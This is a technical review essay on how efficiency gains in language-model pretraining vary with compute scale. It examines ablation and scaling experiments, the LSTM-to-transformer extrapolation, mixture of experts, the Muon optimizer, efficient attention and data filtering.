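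A shrinking gain leads to the opposite error. Suppose a strict filter keeps only the cleanest tenth of the available text. A small run needs little text, so the filter leaves enough for it and gives a gain of 4. A large run uses up the clean text and has to repeat it. If the gain halves with every tenfold increase in compute, then after four such increases, at 10²⁴ FLOP, it is 0.25. The laboratory would expect the filter to cut the compute for its large run by three quarters, but the run would need four times as much compute as it would without the filter. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, names data filtering as a real method that may behave like this.

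Some gains are scale-specific, meaning they hold only at one model size. A team might save 30 percent of the compute for a model with 100 million parameters by tuning the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The same setting could make a model with 50 billion parameters unstable. The saving also disappears in smaller models, though the team may be able to get it back by tuning again at the new size. It would be a mistake to treat the setting as an improvement in method. A related mistake is to compare a tuned new method with an untuned old one, which credits the new method with a benefit that came from the tuning. Ho and colleagues (2024) mentioned that tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and settings of this kind may become less valuable in larger runs.

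Other methods do nothing below a threshold of training compute. For example, a model can be trained by attempting problems and receiving a reward for each correct answer. If a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP never solves a problem, it gets no rewards and the extra training is wasted. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might solve one problem in twenty, which is enough to learn from, and the method might then give a gain of 5. A laboratory that tested the method only at 10²⁰ FLOP would conclude that it did not work. Tests at several sizes would reveal the trend if a gain were growing or shrinking, but here tests at 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP would also show no gain and make the laboratory more confident in its conclusion. Forethought thinks that real reinforcement learning on language models probably depends on scale partly for this reason, but found no conclusive evidence.

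*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) has a simple model of a threshold. The usual assumption is that capability equals A · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The paper replaces this with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) · T

Let T be 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 200 changes nothing, because there is too little compute to make use of the better algorithms. If T then rises to 200, capability is 40,000 with A at 200, compared with 20,000 with A at 100. A laboratory with 100 units of compute could therefore have the improvement and measure no benefit from it, even though the same improvement would double capability at 200 units.

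The paper also suggests that growing gains may be common because developers looked for them. They expected their compute to increase, so they had reason to search for methods that help in large runs and little reason to search for methods they could neither use nor verify. Under a lasting shortage of compute, researchers might find methods that make increasingly good use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If so, the mix of growing and constant gains in the historical record is a poor guide to what a compute-constrained lab would discover.

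### Progress against which baseline

When efficiency gains vary with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same methods. Only training compute changes from year to year, growing at the historical pace of roughly fourfold a year.

The compute-equivalent gain of these models rises by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs. Their gain over dense transformers, which use all of their parameters for every token, stays at 2x, so the rate of progress is zero with that baseline. The gain is constant because Gundlach and colleagues assume that a mixture of experts halves the compute at any scale.

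The 63 percent annual increase comes entirely from the widening gap between the two curves. The gain grows 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, so a fourfold increase in compute raises it by about 70 percent, which is close to 63 percent. After five years at 63 percent, the gain over LSTMs would be 11.5 times what it was at the start, without any new invention. A researcher who knew only the dates and the scores could easily mistake this growth for a steady flow of new ideas.

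The measured efficiency gain also depends on the level of performance used for the comparison. In 2024, Ho and colleagues tracked how quickly the compute needed to match particular older language models fell. It halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, every 5.9 months for GPT-2, and every 6.9 months for Gopher, a much stronger model than either. The halving times differ by up to a factor of 2.5, but they do not get steadily shorter as the target gets harder, as they should if every gain grew with scale. Few suitable models were available to compare, and Ho and colleagues chose not to rely on this method.

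For a laboratory deciding what to build, the relevant comparison is with the method it would otherwise use, which in 2026 is not an LSTM. For the same reason, gains that grow with compute can explain at most part of Ho's puzzle about GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the transformer's enormous advantage over the LSTM contributes nothing to the difference between the two models. The switch from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's could contribute, but only about 18x for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, even by the full equation, which uses an extreme version of Kaplan's rule. That would leave more than 50,000x of the supposed millionfold gain unexplained.

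## The experiments behind the claim that most measured progress needed scale

Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but their estimate does not show which inventions were responsible. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the gain by training small models with and without particular inventions, and could explain less than a factor of 100. They attribute most of the rest to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the switch from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's way of dividing compute between model size and training data. The gains from both changes grow with training compute.

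The first version of the results, from November 2025, accounted for a total gain of 6,930x, and the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning gives the same figure. A revision dated 11 November 2026 lowers it to 3,360x. The figures below come from the revision unless labeled otherwise.

### Removing one improvement at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system, or swaps it for an older one, to measure how much it contributed. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They trained each variant on 20 tokens of text per parameter, tried at least three learning rates, and measured how much compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach. A model with that loss is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing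 among 200 equally likely ones. A modern transformer needs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach that loss.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17x |
| Newer way of encoding token positions (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44x |
| Rescaling values before each layer's main computation instead of after it | 1.87x |
| Simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm) | 1.09x |
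| Newer learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05x |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67x |

None of these reaches 2x. The optimizer comparison also favors SGD, the older method, because it uses a small batch size and high momentum. With batches above 128, SGD did very badly. Gundlach and colleagues measured smaller gains than papers proposing a method tend to report. They noticed that later papers comparing several methods also tend to report much smaller gains than the original papers.

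They then built a "retro" transformer with four of the old components at once. Multiplying the components' separate gains gives a predicted efficiency gain of 3.55x for the modern design over the retro one, but the measured gain was only 1.33x. Over an LSTM, the modern transformer's measured gain was 7.9x, compared with a predicted 21.7x. They explain that components suit one another. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates what each part contributed.

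The size of this shortfall depends on how one measures the gain. The 1.33x is the distance between curves fitted to many runs. In individual training runs, the modern transformer's advantage is 2.7x over the retro one, not far below 3.55x, and 5.9x over the LSTM. Multiplying separate gains clearly overstates the total gain over the LSTM, but the evidence is less clear for the transformer's own components.

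Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their measured 7.9x by estimates from other research of 2x for mixture of experts, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better tokenizers. The product is about 76x, which leaves a further factor of 290 to reach the 22,000x they wanted to explain. If anything, 76x is too high, since the gains may not multiply. The tokenizer estimate also looks high. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes traced it to a comparison with a tokenizer built from English text alone and then applied to several languages, a mistake that few developers would make.

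### Training both designs at a range of sizes

Gundlach and colleagues next looked for gains that change with scale. They trained transformers of 12 sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of 16 sizes, up to 20.5 million. They trained every model on C4, a collection of filtered web text, in passages of 128 tokens. They searched separately for good learning rates for each design, trying eight candidates at each of 11 sizes.

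Much of the evidence that algorithms need scale comes from small experiments. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, the 2017 chip that American officials had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on. Anson Ho wrote in an essay for Epoch AI that he got the impression from talking to Hans Gundlach that a shortage of compute had kept the experiments small.

For each design, Gundlach and colleagues fitted a line through the lowest losses achieved at each level of compute. The exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the two transformers' exponents were close, they concluded that the newer components give gains that stay constant as compute grows.

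That conclusion is reasonable over the range they tested, but weaker when extrapolated far beyond it. Exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 imply that the modern design's advantage would grow by about 1.7 times between 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Most of the components also had no scaling test of their own, so one component's gain could grow with scale while another's shrank, and the two would partly cancel in the combined result. In a separate test of the optimizer, transformers trained with SGD and with AdamW had similar exponents, though the SGD runs were less stable.

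Earlier studies of the LSTM and the transformer do not settle whether their exponents differ. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers had a steeper curve than LSTMs in speech models. In machine translation, Bansal and colleagues found in 2022 little difference between pure transformers and hybrids that included an LSTM, but they measured how error falls with data, not compute. A hybrid also keeps part of the transformer, so it may keep part of its advantage.

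### Extending the lines to 2023

The headline total depends on extending these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues use as the training budget of a leading model in 2023. That is well below the largest runs of the period, such as Google's PaLM, which used about 190 times as much compute in 2022.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, on a log scale |
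|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| Changes with constant gains | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360x | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The two growing gains make up 88 percent of the total on this scale.

The experiments do not separately measure the first two rows, because nobody trained a transformer with Kaplan's split. Gundlach and colleagues instead adjusted the retro transformer's curve using Hoffmann's formula for loss. If the true benefit of Chinchilla's split were smaller than 3.7x, the transformer's share would be larger, and the product of the two would stay the same.

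A gain of 3,360x over 11 years is about 2.1x a year, while a gain of 22,000x over the same period is 2.5x a year. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the remaining 6.5x gap between the two totals could come from data selection, better tokenizers, many smaller inventions, or errors in the exponents. They found much less progress in very small runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain could be only 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would provide in a decade.

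Several widely repeated figures come from the 2025 version and rely on extending the lines further, to 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2025. Forethought cites a gain of 21,400x at that scale and 155x if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. It converts these into doubling times of about 7 and 13 months, which fits a starting date of 2017. Ho's essay gives 2.23x a year, or a doubling about every 10 months, for nearly the same total. The rates differ mostly because they cover different numbers of years, since reaching 21,400x at 2.23x a year takes about 12 years. The 155x figure also depends on scale more than it may seem to, because much of it is the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

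### How much the total could change

The experiments show some growth in the transformer's advantage, but most of the 3,360x is extrapolated. The largest LSTM used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and according to the fitted lines, a transformer could match it with about 14 times less compute. Every larger gain is beyond the range of the LSTM runs.

Ho called this a heroic extrapolation across five orders of magnitude, and it is longer for the LSTM. The total relies on an estimate of how much compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. That estimate is about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than eight orders of magnitude above the compute used to train the largest LSTM in the experiments. Ho also pointed out that scale dependence might itself depend on scale, so the gap between two designs could widen in small runs and then stop widening in larger ones.

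Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents, 0.026, by 25 percent in either direction. The effect on the total depends on which point of the line stays fixed as its slope changes. When they held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they changed only the exponent in the formula, it ranged from 17x to 2,160,000x.

The second range overstates the uncertainty. Shifting an exponent by 0.0065 without adjusting anything else changes the reducible loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP by about 27 percent, so the new line no longer fits the experiments. The range from 485x to 35,860x is consistent with the data and corresponds to 1.8x to 2.6x a year. In all these cases, the two growing gains accounted for most of the total.

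The 25 percent error is hypothetical, though, and the true error could be larger. The statistical uncertainty in each exponent is at most 0.001, but Gundlach and colleagues expect bigger errors from the tuning of the models, the assumed irreducible loss and the choice of data. They tried irreducible losses from 1.6 to 2.2 and found that this choice mattered much less than the exponents did. The transformer's exponent agrees with the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found using the same tokenizer. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 using a different tokenizer and different text.

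### Whether the LSTM had a fair chance

The LSTM's curve is harder to check, because few researchers have studied how it scales. Researchers took years to work out how best to scale the transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that a similar effort might improve the LSTM's curve. They cite SGD as a warning, since researchers long thought it inherently worse than Adam for training transformers, until someone found settings that nearly closed the gap.

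As a precaution, they started from a strong recipe that predates the transformer and tuned learning rates as carefully for the LSTM as for the transformer. The old recipe included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it from memorizing a small dataset. They left dropout out because removing it lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9 in a test on one LSTM. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size.

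The transformers got deeper as they got wider, while the LSTMs in the main comparison always had one layer. As a result, the largest LSTM used 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters to store its vocabulary, with 384 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens. Only about 1.2 million were in the recurrent layer, the part that makes it an LSTM. In the largest transformer, the vocabulary took up less than half of the parameters.

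An LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP or more would have a far larger share of its parameters in its layers, and would probably have several layers. A second layer did not help at small sizes, but that is weak evidence about models this large. Their exponent could be better or worse than 0.067.

A moderately larger experiment could test whether the transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing beyond 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the fitted lines are right, a transformer should match an LSTM trained with 10²⁰ FLOP using about 94 times less compute. If the advantage stops growing at 10¹⁷ FLOP, it should need about 14 times less. The experiment would not require a frontier laboratory. An H100 at 40 percent utilization performs 10²⁰ FLOP in about 70 hours, though the experiment would take more chip time than that because an LSTM has to process text one token at a time, which uses such chips poorly, and a fair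 comparison would need many tuning runs.

### What the accounting leaves out

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. Loss is a poor way to compare datasets because it depends on the text used for testing, so they relied on a large 2024 study that compared datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. The study claimed a 10x gain for its own dataset, but most older web datasets were within about 3x of one another. It is also unclear whether better data gives the same gain at every scale, so some of the progress that the MIT accounting assigns to scale could come from data, or from data and scale together.

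The accounting also excludes the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, though it requires more computation whenever someone uses the model. A measure based on training FLOP also doesn't count the benefit of changes that make a large run stable, or possible at all.

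A commenter on Byrnes's post complained that the MIT team had tested six inventions when the field had produced more than 40. The commenter listed many from recent Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, and put the gain from the new optimizer Muon at about 2x. One of the MIT authors replied that both their paper and the Epoch AI estimate cover only the years from 2012 to mid-2023. The team considered the newer methods important but outside the question it was trying to answer.

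The reply is fair for the 22,000x figure, but it also means the finding describes a period dominated by one change of architecture. The experiments did not include most of the methods that chip-constrained Chinese laboratories have published since 2023.

The same commenter gave an example of how hard it is to separate the effects of algorithms from those of data. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached a given score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, with about 10 times less compute than two openly documented model families from 2023. No published feature of its algorithm obviously explains this. Byrnes suspected that the data was the reason, since DeepMind's dataset had about 20 times as much text from books, but he also thought that unpublished tricks or better tuning were possible.

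### A contest at one model size

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest running since 2024, provides a check at small scale. Entrants try to train a language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. In the main track, the model can use at most about 124 million parameters per token, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. Entrants all use the same data, and every record comes with its code and training logs.

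Total gains in the contest come to roughly 30x, nearly all from using fewer operations. Better use of the chips contributed only about 1.1x, probably because the starting code was already well optimized. The compute-equivalent gain therefore captures most of the time saved here.

The 30x gain came over about two years of the contest, a pace of severalfold a year. The usual figure of about 1.6x a year comes from spreading that gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which assumes that the contest's starting point was typical of how people trained GPT-2 in 2019.

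The 1.6x figure is very close to the rate implied by the 2025 version of the MIT experiments at 10¹⁸ FLOP, since 155x over 11 years is 1.58x a year. The agreement is partly luck, because the MIT figure includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, whereas the speedrun began with a transformer. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the MIT experiments imply a gain of 2.85x and the speedrun's average pace implies 6.8x. The experiments may have missed useful inventions. Contestants also probably found tricks that work only for this model and this target, which would be scale-specific gains.

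The contest's improvements helped a model with 124 million parameters only slightly more than one with 1.5 billion. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the winning changes are unlikely to scale. None of them shows a benefit that grows strongly with scale, which is what the MIT team found for the transformer.

This supports the view that most individual improvements have roughly constant gains. But the contest also selects against gains that grow with scale, because a method that helps only in larger runs would never set a record. The estimates of operations saved are not an independent check, because they come from within the MIT group. AI models helped reconstruct them from the logs.

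### Two readings of the evidence

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts a limit of 10x on improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, based mainly on the MIT experiments. Byrnes reached this limit by allowing 3x for mixture of experts, a little under 1.5x for the other components that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and 2x for methods they did not study. His first version gave 3x to 5x, and he raised it after readers listed methods he had overlooked.

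He tested this against nanochat's 600-fold saving over GPT-2. Besides the 6x from cheaper hardware, he attributed 5x to the learning algorithm, 2.5x to running the hardware more efficiently and 8x to better data. He chose these numbers to multiply to 600 and presented them only as one plausible combination. The speedrun's 30x is higher than his limit of 10x for the learning algorithm. He could attribute the excess to tuning for a single small model, and the evidence does not rule that out.

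Byrnes also concluded that the rate estimated by Ho and colleagues mostly reflects the transformer's widening lead over the LSTM, not new inventions. A commenter objected that the dataset includes many models of different sizes from after 2018. If only scale had changed, later models would do no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, and the statistical method should show no progress. Byrnes agreed that later models are much better at equal compute, partly because of better algorithms. They disagree about how much of the improvement came from algorithms, which is hard to measure because date and compute are closely linked in the data.

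Ho found the MIT results fairly persuasive, but he objected in his Epoch AI essay that models had become much more capable over the previous year without much growth in training compute. An efficiency gain that depends on scale grows only when compute does, so it cannot explain a jump in capability at nearly constant compute. Ho thought better data was a more likely cause, though he allowed that it might also make the scaling curve steeper.

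His objection concerns progress after 2012 to 2023, the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, so it does not contradict their findings, but it makes applying their 88 percent to current progress risky. Forethought suspects an error in the other direction for pretraining, because the MIT accounting treats the gain from mixture of experts as constant, while other research suggests that it grows with scale.

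Ho wanted someone to repeat the experiments with more compute and to test data directly. The 2026 revision still uses the small runs. Patel and Han tested the effect of data in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They compared model recipes ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an openly documented model. They also compared datasets ranging from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection from 2025. On what they call a naive interpretation, their result means that most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data and that work on the models mattered much less.

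Both ends of that comparison are transformers, so it cannot confirm or refute the LSTM's lower exponent.

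## Pre-training methods whose gains hold, grow or shrink at larger scale

Other researchers have tested, at more than one scale, several methods that were not in the MIT experiments. As runs grow, the share of compute saved by a mixture of experts rises, while the share saved by strict data filtering falls. The evidence is mixed on new optimizers and on forms of attention that use less compute.

### Mixture of experts

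In each layer of a transformer, attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters and usually do most of the arithmetic. A mixture of experts replaces each feed-forward network with many networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. If a layer has 64 experts and the router picks one, the layer has 64 times as many feed-forward parameters but does about the same arithmetic per token.

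Engineers can also split the experts into smaller ones and have the router pick more of them. Splitting each of 64 experts into eight gives 512 small experts, and the router picks eight of these instead of one of the original 64. Apart from the larger router, this takes almost the same amount of computation, but it raises the number of possible combinations from 64 to about 10¹⁷. The number of pieces per original expert is called the granularity, G.

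Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, ran more than 100 training experiments with different values of G and fitted this formula for the loss:

L(N, D, G) = c + (a + g/G^γ)/N^α + b/D^β

N is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Granularity, G, lowers only the part of the loss that comes from limited model size. With the fitted constants, raising G from 1 to 16 cuts that part by about 8 percent. Doubling the number of parameters would cut it by about the same amount, because α, the exponent on N, is only 0.115.

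Using the formula to find the best design for each compute budget, they predict that a mixture of experts trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this factor exceeds 40 beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. The factor grows by about 15 percent for every tenfold increase in compute, much more slowly than the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows 2.4-fold.

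Most of that range is extrapolated. The largest model tested had 3.7 billion parameters but used only about 86 million per token, so even the longest training run, 130 billion tokens, would have taken less than 10²⁰ FLOP. The 20x figure is at the edge of the data, and the 40x figure assumes the trend continues for another five orders of magnitude of compute.

For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first worked out, separately for dense models and mixtures of experts, how the learning rate, the batch size and the division of compute between model size and training text should change with the compute budget. In runs of 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, they then varied the share of experts active for each token from 100 percent down to 0.8 percent. At every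 budget, loss fell as the share fell, and the gain over dense models grew with compute.

For a design with 3.1 percent of its experts active and a granularity of 12, the fitted formula gives a gain of about 2.9x at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 4.6x at 10²⁰ and 7.2x at 10²². The gain grows by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute.

They checked the prediction for 10²² FLOP with a much bigger pair of models. One was a mixture of experts that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token. The other was a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, so it needed about seven times the training compute. After training on the same trillion tokens, the models' losses differed by about 0.01, and the mixture of experts had a slightly higher average benchmark score, 45.5 against 44.0.

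The two models differed more on some individual tests than they did on average. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the mixture of experts scored 35.7 and the dense model 48.0, but the mixture of experts led by 16 points on one coding test. The dense model also learned faster at first, so a comparison early in training would have favored it.

### Why the estimates for mixture of experts disagree

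At 10²⁰ FLOP, Krajewski and colleagues estimate a 20x gain, and the Ant Group formula gives 4.6x. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a flat 2x in the MIT accounting.

Tian and colleagues at Ant Group attribute their lower estimate partly to tuning. Krajewski's team used the same training settings throughout, whereas Tian's team adjusted them to each budget. Tian's team found that in large runs, mixtures of experts train best with larger batches and slightly lower learning rates than dense models, so shared settings can favor one design over the other. Krajewski's models were also sparser, activating 1/64 of their expert parameters against 1/32 in Tian's base design, and sparser models save more compute. The two teams also defined granularity differently, so the same value of G means experts half as large in Tian's experiments.

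The MIT figure comes from a survey of earlier comparisons, not an experiment. One of them, on image models, found slightly less than 2x, and another found substantially less. Gundlach and colleagues present 2x as a conservative bound and acknowledge that the gains from newer ways of increasing the number of experts may depend on scale. Forethought objects to treating this gain as constant, based on the 7x and 20x estimates. The objection is stronger for models trained today than for those trained up to 2023, because the fine-grained designs behind the higher figures mostly came later.

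In a well-known 2022 study, Aidan Clark and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the advantage of a mixture of experts shrinks as models grow and that dense models would eventually overtake it. They had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Their scaling law is the only one of the earlier laws listed in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) that leaves out the amount of training text. Krajewski and colleagues showed that a mixture of experts needs more text than a dense model to reach its potential, so enlarging the model without adding text hurts it more. When developers increase both, its advantage grows.

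Two teams using different designs and tuning methods found that the gain grows with scale, and the larger test extends to about 10²² FLOP. This is fairly good evidence that the gain grows, but its size is not well established. Both teams counted only operations, and on real hardware, sending data between experts on different chips offsets some of the compute saving.

### Muon and other new optimizers

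AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models for most of the past decade. It gives each parameter its own step size, based on how large its recent gradients have been. A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the parameter changes.

Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, updates each weight matrix as a whole. The average of a matrix's recent gradients usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Muon replaces this average, M = USVᵀ, where S holds the strengths of the directions, with approximately UVᵀ. This makes all directions roughly equal in strength, so the model also learns from patterns that the strong ones would otherwise obscure. Soap, Shampoo and Kron are also matrix-based optimizers.

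Moonshot AI, the Beijing laboratory that develops the Kimi models, reported in 2025 that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW across models from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. That would make the gain constant over this range.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many of the speedups claimed for new optimizers came from badly tuned baselines. When they adjusted only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe, a 100-million-parameter model trained up to twice as fast, a gain as large as that claimed for most new optimizers.

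One study compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the amount of text Chinchilla recommends (about 20 tokens per parameter). No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. For the matrix-based optimizers, including Muon, the speed-up fell from 1.3x or 1.4x on the smallest models to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the Chinchilla amount. Moonshot had tested only the Chinchilla amount.

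These speed-ups are measured in tokens. Muon adds some arithmetic to every step, which a good implementation can keep below 10 percent, so a 1.1x saving in tokens could save almost no compute.

But the tuning method may have caused the shrinking trend. Wen and colleagues searched thoroughly for good settings on models with up to about half a billion parameters, then extrapolated from those settings to the 1.2-billion-parameter models. If the extrapolation suited AdamW better than Muon, Muon's advantage would appear to shrink.

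*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) supports this explanation. It used a set of rules called μP to change the learning rate as a model gets wider, and a matching rule for weight decay, which steadily pulls parameters toward zero. With these rules, Muon, Soap and Shampoo kept a speed-up of about 1.4x over a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues tested models of nearly the same sizes, so the two results conflict directly.

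Newer work has not settled the conflict. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of Muon and AdamW in which Muon's saving in training tokens shrank as models grew. That comparison's formula related loss only to total compute, so it could not represent this change. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) tested longer training instead of larger models. AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon at most training lengths, with no clear trend. Another optimizer, ADANA, started behind Muon and caught up as training got longer, so its gain seems to grow with training length.

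If the decline measured by Wen and colleagues continued at the same rate, Muon would lose its advantage over AdamW at about 3 billion parameters. But Moonshot chose a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. This is some indirect evidence that the decline stops or was never real, since Moonshot had good reason to check before committing to a run of that size. Measuring the gain directly at that scale would require training a second trillion-parameter model with AdamW.

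### What Muon needed at large scale

Developers had to change Muon to make it work in large models. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) lists these changes, which include adding weight decay and adjusting the size of the updates. Moonshot then ran into another problem while preparing Kimi K2. Attention gives each pair of tokens a score, and with Muon some of these scores grew far beyond their normal range. Very high scores make a token attend almost entirely to one other token and can make the loss jump.

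Moonshot's remedy, MuonClip, checks the highest score in each attention head and shrinks the weights that produced it if it exceeds a limit. Scores rarely get that high in small runs, so MuonClip doesn't change the compute-equivalent gain there, but a large run may get none of the gain without it.

A laboratory's hardware can also affect which optimizer looks best. A separate benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked two refined versions of Adam above Muon, which Wen and colleagues think was largely because of batch size. Semenov's team seems to have worked mostly on one to eight H100s, and used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens in its most carefully tuned experiments. Wen's team had chips equivalent to about 12 H100s and used batches of at least 400,000 tokens. Small batches give noisy gradients, which favors methods that average out the noise. A laboratory with few chips could reasonably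 choose an optimizer that suits small batches, then find that another works better on a large cluster.

### Cheaper forms of attention

Standard attention compares each token with every token before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear attention avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. Sparse attention compares each token with only a selection of earlier tokens. Hybrid designs use a method that takes less compute in most layers and full attention in the rest.

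The number of operations that more efficient attention can save depends mainly on the length of the text, not on the size of the training run. In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, attention's comparisons between tokens add about 8 percent to the other arithmetic when passages are 4,096 tokens long, so even removing them entirely would give a gain of only 1.08x. At 131,072 tokens, the comparisons need more than twice as many operations as everything else, and removing them would give about 3.7x. Developers do most pre-training on fairly short passages, so more efficient attention helps more in later training on long texts and when people use the finished model.

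Methods that reduce the compute used for attention may make larger models worse, even when small models show no loss. In January 2025, MiniMax, a Shanghai laboratory, released a large hybrid model with full attention in one of every eight layers. It returned to full attention in every layer with its M2 model that October. MiniMax reported that small hybrid models had matched full attention on the usual benchmarks, but larger ones were clearly weaker at multi-step reasoning. It added that such weaknesses are hard to detect because the tests that reveal them require capable models and a lot of compute.

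This is the most worrying pattern for a compute-constrained lab because the small tests showed no problem, not even a shrinking gain. But MiniMax did not publish a series of otherwise identical models at increasing sizes, so it is hard to tell how much of the weakness came from scale rather than its particular design.

Moonshot reached a more favorable conclusion the same month with Kimi Linear, a hybrid with one full-attention layer for every three linear ones. The hybrid did better overall than full attention in models that had 48 billion parameters, used 3 billion per token and were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In Moonshot's smaller scaling experiments, the hybrid's compute-equivalent gain was about 1.16x.

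DeepSeek chose sparse attention for V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025. A small component scores the earlier tokens and selects about 2,000 of them for the main attention mechanism. DeepSeek added this to an existing model with 671 billion parameters and reported benchmark results about equal to the original's. The test was much larger than Moonshot's, but the model had first learned with full attention, so the result does not show how a model trained with sparse attention from the start would compare.

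MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek tested different designs, so their results can all be correct. A method that can look up exact earlier tokens, in some layers or for a selection of tokens, should lose less than one that relies mostly on summaries. None of the three has published results showing how the gain changes as compute grows, for example from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Data filtering

Most developers take text from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and remove what looks like junk. Filters range from simple rules, such as requiring a few common English words, to classifiers trained to recognize good writing. DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered dataset, has about 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1.6 percent of the 240 trillion in the collection it came from.

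A large training run uses up the available strictly filtered text and has to repeat it. Earlier research found that the returns from repetition diminish after about four passes. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the largest known, would need about 41 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, or 11 passes over the strictly filtered dataset DCLM-Baseline.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested data filtering at a range of scales in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They could not train on all of Common Crawl, so they applied the filters to random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. This kept the relative sizes of the filtered and unfiltered datasets about the same as in the full crawl. They trained dense models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, often for many passes over the data, and measured loss on three collections of cleaner text.

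On the smallest sample, the raw text gave worse results at low compute than any of five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 percent of it. At high compute, the raw text gave the best results. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the raw text than on any filtered version, but the 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of ever doing better on the raw text than on four of the five filtered versions.

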